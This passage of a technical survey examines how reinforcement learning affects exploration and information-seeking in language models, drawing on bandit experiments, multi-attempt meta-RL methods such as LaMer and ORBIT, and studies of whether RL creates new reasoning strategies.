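The matrix Σ records which directions the group's vectors already cover, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose all eight responses have vectors of length 1, seven of which are identical and the eighth perpendicular to them. If λ is 1, each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8 and the eighth gets 1/2.

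Tuyls and colleagues added this bonus to the reward while training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On AIME 2024, the resulting model did as well with 80 attempts as the GRPO-trained model with 256. Across three mathematics benchmarks, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's pass@256. It also kept up with its starting model at large k, where reasoning-trained models usually fall behind.

Other remedies change the updates. Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both select the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov leaves these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, reports that KL-Cov raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2. The 7-billion-parameter version gained only two points. *What Broke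 & Why* found that Clip-Cov slowed collapse but did not always prevent it.

Zhou's method protects only the problems at risk. It samples the starting model eight times on each problem. If all eight attempts fail, it drops the usual reward for that problem and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour on it.

| Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
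| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with a general entropy bonus (one run) | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with protection for risky problems | 29.0% | 73.0% |

The general entropy bonus increased coverage but reduced accuracy, which makes sense because it also discourages the model from settling on correct answers it has already learned. Protecting selected problems improved both coverage and accuracy. These results come from one model and need repeating on others, but together with Tuyls and colleagues' results, they suggest that narrowing comes from how people usually run this training and is not an inevitable result of rewarding correct answers.

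### What the starting model must already contain

A bonus can only reward a solution that turns up. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this into a theorem about the cost of search. They define a coverage coefficient

C = the largest value of p\*(y) / p₀(y) over all responses y

where p₀ is the starting model and p\* is the best model that the KL-penalised objective allows. If a good proof has a probability of one in a million at the start and 50% in the ideal model, C is at least 500,000. That is roughly how many samples it takes to meet such a proof by chance.

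Search has two costs in this theory, the number of responses the model generates and the number that somebody has to check. Clever exploration can make the second small even if coverage is poor, which is valuable when checking a response means paying an expert or running a slow program. But no algorithm in the framework can get the number of generated responses below about C. (The bound stops growing at exp(R_max/τ), where R_max is the largest possible reward, because the KL penalty stops even the ideal model from raising any response's probability by a larger factor.)

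Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses close to the minimum number of checks and needs a manageable amount of sampling whenever C is manageable. It does this by continuing to use the starting model to decide which responses to explore. Foster and colleagues argue that methods that only add a bonus to the training objective can't guarantee the same efficiency.

Exploring step by step can greatly reduce the computation needed to find a solution. If a solution has 20 steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time, a complete solution appears about once in a million attempts. An algorithm that can check whether each step is promising needs only about two tries per step. Foster and colleagues prove a reduction of this kind under extra assumptions about how well simple features predict the value of a step.

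The proofs cover a simplified model in which, roughly speaking, training adjusts only the last layer of the network, but they still help explain the experiments. GRPO with groups of eight will hardly ever sample a one-in-a-million solution, and a novelty bonus helps only if it leads the model to that solution through intermediate steps. Distillation avoids the problem by supplying the solution from outside the model.

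### Narrow answers and the search for information

None of these results measures whether a model gathers information well during a task. Pass@k measures whether at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and the model can't use what it found in one attempt to guide another.

Training could make an agent's actions more predictable and its search more thorough at the same time. Suppose an agent runs a second search in 60% of its attempts and is right more often when it does. Rewarding correct answers might raise that share to 95%. The entropy of the decision would fall from 0.67 to 0.20 nats, even though the agent would gather more information. If the second search usually wasted one of the agent's limited rounds, the same training would teach the agent to skip it.

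Training on mathematics problems does little to reward seeking information, because everything the model needs is already in the prompt. The model might learn to check its own work, but it gets no practice at deciding which fact to look up or which machine to test. The falls in pass@k are therefore very weak evidence about the uncertainty bonus φ, since a model could lose half its ways of solving an algebra problem without becoming less likely to try an unfamiliar arm.

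Narrowing could still do harm by making a model overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. A model that wrongly gives its first guess a 99% chance of being right has almost no reason to use a query to check it. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that models tend to verify and correct their own work where their token entropy is high, so training that removes this uncertainty might also remove some of the checking. Both findings are correlations, and neither shows that a trained agent stops looking sooner.

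## What does reinforcement learning on exploration tasks teach?

Training on mathematics gives a model little practice at gathering information, but developers can also train it on tasks that require this, such as bandit problems and guessing games. Whether the model learns to explore from these tasks depends on which rewards are credited to each choice.

Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.6, and an unknown arm is equally likely to give 1 every time or 0 every time. With only one round, the safe arm is better, because the unknown arm gives 0.5 on average. With two rounds, choosing the safe arm twice gives a total of 1.2, while trying the unknown arm first gives 1.3 on average. The first round gives an average of 0.5. In the second, the player stays with the unknown arm if it gave 1 and otherwise switches to the safe arm, for an average of 0.8.

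A training method that credits each choice only with the reward from the same round would compare 0.5 with 0.6 and teach the model to take the safe arm, however long the game. To learn the better strategy, the model needs some credit in round one for what it earns in round two. If that later reward counts at a fraction γ of its value (the discount factor), exploring wins when

0.5 + 0.8γ > 0.6 + 0.6γ

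which means when γ is above 0.5. With n rounds and full credit for later rewards, the unknown arm is worth trying first unless the safe arm pays more than n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two rounds and 0.98 for fifty.

### Gemma 2 learns to try more buttons

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 50-round bandit games with coloured buttons, then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning. The starting models were instruction-tuned, although the paper calls them pre-trained. Each button's average payoff was between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, individual payoffs varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1, so a single press revealed little about how good a button was.

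With ten buttons and written step-by-step reasoning, the 2B model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger models 65%. Without the reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. Coverage stopped rising after roughly ten rounds, even when the researchers extended the game to 100. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. The 27B model's coverage rose to almost 90% when the buttons were labelled with numbers instead of colours.

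The 2B model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the history. To measure this frequency bias, Schmied and colleagues created histories of a few random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 more times and measured the probability the model gave each button. The 2B model favoured the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though another button had a better record. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose greedily. The preprint attributes the bias to pretraining, and the later version adds that small models may not be capable enough. Schmied and colleagues did not test a base model in either version, so instruction tuning could also have contributed.

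The 27B model could describe a better strategy than the one it followed. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate a score for every button and choose accordingly. They report that it correctly identified the highest-scoring button in 87% of rounds. But in those rounds, it pressed that button only about 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

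The researchers describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, but their sample transcript suggests that the mistake can come before the model acts. The model had tried only the blue and green buttons. It correctly gave the untried buttons an infinite score and wrote that it would explore them later. It then contradicted this calculation by writing that green had the highest score, and chose green.

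In reinforcement learning, Schmied and colleagues used the points the models earned as rewards and credited each choice with the rewards from the rest of the game, so exploring could earn credit for later rewards, as in the two-armed example. After 30,000 updates, the 2B model's coverage of the ten buttons had risen by 12 percentage points, to about half, although it had fallen during the first 10,000. They evaluated the models at temperature 0, so random sampling doesn't explain the increase.

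Frequency bias also weakened. With up to ten repetitions in the history, the share of choices going to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%. Most of those choices shifted to buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far, whose share rose from 8% to 35%. This shift could be useful exploration or just less consistent choice. The bias remained strong when the history contained many repetitions.

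A one-point bonus for the first try of each button in a game raised coverage further, from 50% to 70%, and lowered regret. One point is at least as large as any possible gap between two buttons' averages, so an untried button becomes attractive even when the choice gets no credit for later rounds. The bonus therefore rewards novelty even when there is no time left to use what the model finds.

Greater coverage did not always help. Schmied and colleagues write in the main text that training lowered the 9B model's regret, but they acknowledge in the appendix that the model did better without training in the same experiment. They suggest that 50 rounds may have been too few to make up for the reward lost during the extra exploration. With 20 buttons, even the untrained 27B model had lower regret than UCB, which has to spend the first 20 of its 50 rounds trying each button once.

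The models mostly lacked information about the buttons. Forcing them to press every button once at the start sharply reduced regret and let the untrained 27B model almost match UCB.

Written reasoning and training both contributed to the trained models' results. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the 2B model did only about as well as it had with reasoning and no training. Doubling the reasoning allowance during training, from 256 to 512 tokens, made the 2B model perform as well as the trained 9B model.

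### Qwen2.5 learns to settle sooner

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Greedy Wins* that training made a model greedier. They used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which they call "pre-trained", on five-armed bandits. The prompt listed how often the model had pulled each arm and that arm's average payoff. Training games lasted 50 rounds and test games lasted 300.

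The study compared several kinds of training. One version of reinforcement learning rewarded the model with the actual payoffs. A second used the chosen arm's true average payoff, scaled so that the best arm earned 1 and the worst 0, which removed the randomness of individual payoffs from the reward. A third gave a reward of 1 when the model chose the arm UCB would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. In a supervised version, the model learned to reproduce worked UCB calculations.

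The UCB-imitating version credited each choice only with its own reward. It could still teach exploration because UCB's choices already take the value of information into account. In the two-round example, UCB would try the unknown arm first, and a model that did the same would be rewarded immediately.

These are the results for the 7B model on the kind of bandit it trained on, with 64 test games for each player:

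| Player | Greedy choices, first 50 rounds | Rounds on the best arm, out of 300 | Suffix failures at round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 90% | 72% | 16 of 64 |
| UCB | 83% | 81% | 2 of 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no further training | 49% | 63% | 0 of 64 |
| Reinforcement learning on payoffs | 78% | 80% | 1 of 64 |
| Reinforcement learning on true averages | 84% | 81% | 2 of 64 |
| Reinforcement learning to imitate UCB | 85% | 86% | 5 of 64 |
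| Supervised training on UCB | 84% | 81% | 4 of 64 |

Training to imitate UCB raised the share of greedy choices from 49% to 85%. It also raised the rate of suffix failures (here, games in which the model never chose the best arm again after round 50) from 0 to 7.8%. UCB's own rate was 3.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that training improves average results partly by making models stop exploring too soon.

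UCB chooses greedily 83% of the time, so the rise in greedy choices is not a fault in itself. Before training, the model spread its choices so widely that it chose worse arms in more than a third of its rounds. The suffix failures are more worrying, but there were very few of them. The trained model had five and UCB had two, and if both were equally likely to fail, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The untrained model had none, which is better evidence of a change, since a five-to-zero split would occur about 6% of the time if training had made no difference.

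### How a copy of UCB can abandon an arm

UCB chooses the arm with the best average in most rounds. A student that always did so would therefore earn most of the imitation reward without learning how the uncertainty bonus works. The 7B model's written reasoning shows that it settled on an altered formula:

UCB: score = Q + c·√(ln t / N)

Trained model: score = Q + c·√(ln(N + 1) / N)

Here Q is an arm's average payoff so far, N is the number of times the player has pulled it, t is the number of rounds played and c is a constant. Under UCB, t keeps growing while a neglected arm's N stays the same, so the arm's bonus slowly rises until the player tries it again. In the altered formula, an arm's score doesn't change until the model pulls it, so the model never returns to that arm if another arm's average stays above that score.

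Suppose the best arm's first two pulls happen to average 0, while a rival arm keeps averaging 0.8. With c = 1, the altered formula keeps the best arm's score at 0.74, so the rival is always chosen. UCB with the same c would return to the best arm after about 20 rounds. But Chen and colleagues set c to 0.5 for their UCB teacher, which would delay the return until nearly round 400, after the game had ended. This helps explain why UCB also had a few suffix failures.

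The altered formula appeared in 98% of this model's written reasoning, but the model often made arithmetic mistakes. When its choice differed from the formula's, it picked the arm with the best average more than 86% of the time. The correct UCB formula had appeared early in training, often with wrong calculations. Chen and colleagues suspect that these errors led to bad results, which caused training to discourage the formula. A model they trained on arms with rewards of either 0 or 1 learned a different bonus, c/√N, which also ignores t.

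The two versions that learned from payoffs or true averages were also trained under conditions that favored stopping exploration early. Chen and colleagues discounted rewards by 5% per round, so a payoff 14 rounds later counted about half as much, and no training game lasted more than 50 rounds. Occasionally rechecking a bad-looking arm might raise the total payoff over 300 rounds but add little under these conditions.

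Supervised imitation can be very accurate on familiar bandits. In Schmied and colleagues' tests, it also brought Gemma 2 2B close to UCB's regret, whether or not the examples included written calculations. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, the supervised model trained on payoffs of 0 and 1 did badly when payoffs could be negative. It made mistakes when adding negative numbers, and in one test it did not follow its own scores in 78% of its choices. The model trained by reinforcement learning to imitate UCB held up better with negative payoffs.

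All the trained 7B models could play games six times longer than those they had trained on. They did worse on bandits where payoffs were noisier but the arms' average payoffs were no further apart. Identifying the best arm in those games takes more pulls, so a model that settles early is more likely to settle on the wrong one.

### Why training had opposite effects

The best explanation for the difference between the two studies is that the models behaved differently before training. Gemma 2 2B settled on a few buttons too early, while Qwen2.5-7B kept switching for too long. Training on points can correct either problem, making Gemma explore more and Qwen explore less.

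Chen and colleagues' 3B model supports this explanation. Before training, it was greedy in 86% of the first 50 rounds and had suffix failures in 8 of 64 games. Reinforcement learning on true averages lowered its greedy rate to 78% and eliminated the failures at round 50. During training, the 3B model explored more at first and then less, while the 7B model explored less and less. But the 3B model still had nine failures when it was rewarded for imitating UCB, so not every reward fixed the problem.

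The history format may also have contributed. Schmied and colleagues listed every button press and its payoff, so the model saw long runs of the same button. Chen and colleagues used a summary that names each arm only once. The format can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues' 3B model was greedy even with the summary.

The studies also relied on different measures, action coverage for Gemma 2 and greedy frequency for Qwen2.5. Over 50 rounds, a model that presses each of ten buttons once and then always picks the best one has full coverage, and at least 80% of its choices are greedy. Compared with a model that switches aimlessly among four buttons, it would look more exploratory in the Gemma 2 study and greedier in the Qwen2.5 study.

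### Practice on many kinds of task

Training on bandits alone might teach a model only how to play bandits. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, therefore used ten kinds of task that require gathering information, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and a bandit. In their method, PAPRIKA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempts most tasks 20 times each, at a temperature of 1.5. The model is then trained to imitate the best attempt at each task, which is the one that succeeds in the fewest turns. Finally, preference tuning favours that attempt over a randomly chosen worse one at the same task.

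PAPRIKA differs from standard reinforcement learning because the model doesn't keep making new attempts as it improves. Tajwar and colleagues chose this approach because it needs less computing power. But it handles the credit problem similarly, by comparing whole attempts. A question in Twenty Questions gets no reward by itself, but training favours it if it was part of a quick success. Preference tuning can therefore encourage a model to gather information if the preferred examples demonstrate this.

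In the paper's version of the bandit task, the model has 20 pulls and then names the best arm, so only the final answer counts. Training on the other nine kinds of task raised its success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. This is good evidence of transfer, although the paper lists only one bandit task for testing. In further tests that left out one kind of task at a time, the model usually improved on the omitted kind but gained very little on Mastermind, where the player guesses a hidden code.

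Training on all ten kinds of task together increased average success by 47% relative to the starting level. The model also needed fewer turns, which suggests it asked better questions and made better guesses. However, PAPRIKA can reinforce a strategy only if the starting model sometimes uses it successfully, much as reasoning training can reinforce only the solutions the model samples.

### Rewarding an attempt for what it reveals

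Another approach gives the model several attempts at the same task and rewards early attempts for success in later ones. This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains the model to learn better from its own experience in a new task. At test time the weights stay fixed, so the model learns only by reading the record of its attempts.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to Qwen3-4B, a model that has already had instruction tuning. Their method, LaMer, allows three attempts. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and it can read the note and the earlier attempt when it tries again. The return for an action in the first attempt is

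G = g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃

where g₁ is the reward from that action to the end of the attempt, and g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the next two attempts. The default γ is 0.6. At γ = 0, a failed attempt that reveals where the mines are in Minesweeper would earn nothing for doing so.

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards each attempt separately. The table shows the share of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts. "Ordinary training" refers to the best-performing standard algorithm they tried.

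| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |

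In Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer does worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. A model that gives up some early success to gather information would produce this pattern. Some of the gain could also come from variety, since a model that repeats a failed plan gains nothing from another attempt. LaMer preserved more of the original variety in the model's attempts than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

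Sokoban further complicates the interpretation, because LaMer was still about 12 points ahead after three attempts even though the player can see the whole board and has nothing hidden to discover. LaMer probably learned to correct its plans. Without the notes it wrote between attempts, its success on Sokoban fell from 55.9% to 34.8%. On all three tasks, keeping only the notes worked at least as well as keeping both the notes and the full record. The model chose its actions in non-thinking mode, but writing the notes is also a kind of reasoning.

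LaMer kept its lead on harder versions of the games, by 10 points in Sokoban with the most boxes and by 5 in Minesweeper with the most mines. Models trained on four kinds of household chore in a text-based world were also tested on two new kinds in the same world. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and on 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%.

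### Transfer to unfamiliar games

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to different games in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes their method, ORBIT, as an extension of LaMer's approach to more diverse tasks. ORBIT trains Qwen3 on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model plays each game three times and can see its earlier attempts. Its reward is the number of wins, and later wins count as much as earlier ones. Thinking is on during training and testing.

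The test games were Maze and Mastermind. These are the 8B model's success rates on the third attempt, with a measure of exploration in the maze:

| Training | Maze | Mastermind | New maze positions on attempt two, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 22% | 27% | 1.64 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games | 45% | 21% | 4.11 |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% | 4.69 |

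The difference is largest in Mastermind, where the model gets only three guesses per attempt. Ordinary training rewards a win within a single attempt. ORBIT also rewards failed guesses that narrow down the possibilities for the next attempt, so it rewards gathering information, as the two-armed example requires.

However, ordinary training and ORBIT differ in more than the reward. Ordinary training never showed the model its earlier attempts, so the model may have gathered useful information and then failed to use it. Training a version with the same three-attempt record, but rewarding each attempt separately, would help isolate the effect of the reward.

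The maze results also suggest that much of the extra exploration doesn't depend on ORBIT's reward, since ordinary training accounts for about four fifths of the increase in new positions. This comparison is imperfect because it includes only mazes where the first attempt failed, and a better model probably fails on harder mazes.

Mastermind also resembles Wordle, one of the training games, since both involve guessing a hidden sequence from feedback. But this similarity doesn't guarantee transfer. PAPRIKA gained little on Mastermind when Tajwar and colleagues left that game out of training, even though their training tasks included Wordle.

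Larger models benefited more from ORBIT, mainly on later attempts. The 14B version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on average across the two test games. Its first-attempt success rate was sometimes lower than that of smaller versions. Lin and colleagues suggest this may mean it used the first attempt to gather information, which is plausible, but a low first score could also result from poor play.

*Connect the Dots* (2026) extends the idea from repeated attempts at one task to different tasks in the same environment. The agent alternates between solving a task and updating its notes about the environment. Training credits each step with both immediate and future rewards, so the agent can get credit for writing a note that helps with a later task. According to the paper, the training tasks must give the agent enough incentive to update and reuse its notes. If the agent could solve every task just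 as well from scratch, good notes would lead to no more reward than bad ones, so training would not favour them.

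## Has reinforcement learning produced information-seeking that human text never showed?

No experiment has yet shown that reinforcement learning produces information-seeking that is absent from human text. Models trained on games such as Wordle and Minesweeper do get better at gathering information, but they had already been trained on text about people doing the same thing. Researchers have to decide what would count as new before they can test whether reinforcement learning created the behaviour.

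The claim that reinforcement learning has produced new information-seeking could mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. The absence claim is that nothing in the training text demonstrates the behaviour. The rarity claim is that a base model could produce the behaviour but almost never does. The recombination claim is that the base model already has all the parts, and reinforcement learning teaches it to combine them.

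It is very hard to show that a kind of information-seeking was absent from an ordinary language model's training text. That text includes explanations of UCB, programs that run it, lab notebooks in which a chemist repeats a puzzling measurement, and detective stories in which someone gives up an evening to check an alibi. All of these show someone giving something up to learn something. A keyword search would miss most of them.

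The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the behaviour. If it is described as an exact sequence of presses, any good play in a newly invented button game is new, because nobody has written that sequence down. But people have long advised trying the option you know least about, so the general strategy is not new. The altered UCB formula that Qwen2.5 learned is a borderline case, since it may not appear in any textbook but differs from the textbook version in only one term.

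Researchers can test the rarity claim by sampling, but they would need about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million. A different prompt might also make the behaviour far more common. Long behaviours are almost always rare, even when no single step is unusual, so an investigation with many steps could fit both the rarity claim and the recombination claim.

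### Self-checking came before reinforcement learning

The best-known report of a new behaviour concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its developers applied reinforcement learning to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without instruction tuning it first. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that they described an "aha moment" in training, when the model began to reconsider what it had already written, often with phrases such as "wait". This self-checking is related to information-seeking, but it is not information-seeking in the full sense because it brings in no new facts. Researchers have traced its origin in some detail.

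*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems. The base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in some of its answers. R1-Zero did so more often, but its more reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also found self-reflection in a small Qwen2.5 base model, though much less than in a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a model trained without reinforcement learning received its own mistaken reasoning followed by "Wait," and continued by writing that its answer was probably wrong.

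Habits like these may also determine how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, summarises a 2025 study by Gandhi and colleagues that identified four: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Models that lacked these habits improved less under the same reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on text rich in such habits substantially increased later gains. This suggests that reinforcement learning needs examples of the habits, and that text can supply them.

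Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They counted how often it appeared when the models solved problems from MATH-500, a standard mathematics test:

| Model and training stage | Score before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, late pretraining on selected data | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
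| OLMo-3 7B base, reinforcement learning | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base, reinforcement learning | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B base, reinforcement learning (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B base, reinforcement learning (General-Reasoner) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B base, supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |

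OLMo-3 began using "wait" during a late stage of pretraining whose data included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then multiplied the word's frequency. Kou and colleagues also examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. The exception was General-Reasoner, whose base model may have had reasoning traces in its pretraining data.

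Reinforcement learning can also remove the habit. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,", which raised the word's frequency to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in about three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A run with a higher length limit gave nearly the same result, so a penalty on long answers doesn't explain why the word disappeared.

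These findings are strong evidence about where the word "wait" comes from but weaker evidence about the origin of checking, because a model can recheck a sum without saying so. The Qwen models also clearly learned something from reinforcement learning that counting "wait" does not measure.

### New combinations of old skills

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach something new comes from artificial tasks in which researchers control which skills a model starts with. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used 25 functions with meaningless names, such as func_16, that transform a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or rotating it. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions separately, then hid the definitions and trained it further on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The test problems used functions that had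 not appeared in this second stage.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two nested functions | Accuracy on three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at best |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training on pairs of functions taught the model a method that also worked on longer chains. On problems with five nested functions, the trained model scored 4 points higher than the starting model with one attempt and about 25 points higher with 1,024. In most studies of ordinary mathematics, by contrast, the gap closes as attempts increase. Yuan and colleagues suggest that those studies used problems the starting model could already solve, which left little reason to learn a new skill.

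The skill also carried over to Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Llama had learned the basic arithmetic for this game but had no reinforcement learning on it. Its accuracy with three numbers was about 17% without the string training, 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions and 35% after reinforcement learning that included pairs of functions. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basic skills of Countdown failed completely.

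These results support the recombination claim but not the absence claim. Llama's training data must have included a great deal of ordinary code with one function call inside another, though not with these functions.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with an arithmetic task. The numbers run from 0 to 10 and wrap around, and each has a scrambled label. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations, so working forwards is natural. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, so it is easier to work backwards. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct one or both methods on short problems, then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps.

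| Methods taught beforehand | Accuracy on 6–9 steps before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods learned which one suited each problem. The forwards-only model got 11% of the find-the-start problems right before and after reinforcement learning, while random guessing would get 9%. Qwen's original training text surely included equations solved backwards, but after intensive practice at working forwards, the model apparently no longer tried this. So reinforcement learning can fail to recover a method even when the training text contains it.

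In a further test, the model had to chain several of these problems together. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a great deal if the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, the training didn't help at all, even though the model could solve each problem separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the string experiment.

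A likely explanation from Qu's experiments is that knowing the parts is not enough unless the model sometimes combines them by chance. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Three small models learned each operation separately with near-perfect accuracy. Some versions also saw 100 examples that combined the two. All versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions.

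| Model | Combined examples seen | Problems solved within 64 attempts, before | Success on one attempt, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 7.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3% | 97.9% |

Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created the skill from nothing in Gemma without combined examples. Qu found that before any reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough to start the learning. The test that found no successes used only 9,600 attempts. At a rate of 6 in 128,000, a test of that size would find none about 64% of the time.

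This can reconcile the two larger studies. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs of functions, and their model already solved about 5% of three-function problems before the second stage. The arithmetic model had to start with chains of three to five parts and probably never completed one.

Other studies show that results depend heavily on the training problems. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on two mathematical skills separately and found that they usually failed when a problem needed both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) included chains of two problems in training, which raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

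The shape of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones. The models stayed unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)). In program-writing tasks, Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that new depth of combination came from supervised training on a few examples that had no shortcut, not from reinforcement learning.

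### When researchers know the whole training text

An experimenter who generates all the pretraining data knows exactly what it contains. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) generated theirs from a small artificial language in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a network on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. Because the rules were known, a program could check every step the network wrote.

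The trained network solved problems that the pretrained one rarely solved even when given many more attempts. It first became more reliable at the basic rewrites. It then began to merge them, doing several successive rewrites in one step or several independent ones at once, and later reused these merged steps as a stable set of methods. A network that only imitated its own successful attempts improved quickly at first but then stalled, and it produced many invalid shortcuts.

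This result also held in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model. After reinforcement learning, it found valid compressed solutions to a logic circuit simplification task within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely found them in 1,024. The new methods also worked with different variables and on a type of problem the model had not had to solve in training.

This is the clearest demonstration so far of training building a procedure that the original text did not spell out. But when Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the pretraining data, new strategies appeared only if pretraining had organised the basic rewrites into procedures that could later be compressed. Problems described as "rarely solved" may also have been solved occasionally by luck, as Qu found with Gemma.

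Studies in which the pretraining data is known can also support the opposite conclusion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which the pretraining data contained several answer formats. Reinforcement learning always made the model converge on one of them, which was not necessarily the one that worked best.

None of these tasks involves seeking information, since each prompt contains everything the model needs. They show that reinforcement learning can combine familiar steps into a new procedure. It could plausibly do the same with noticing what is unknown, finding a test, giving something up to run it, and using the result, but nobody has shown this under the same controls.

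### Does written doubt do any work?

A reasoning model that writes "Wait, is that correct?" sounds as if it is questioning its work, but it might only be repeating a phrase common in written reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, argue that the words matter because a model generates each token from the text before it, so later steps can respond to a doubt once it is written.

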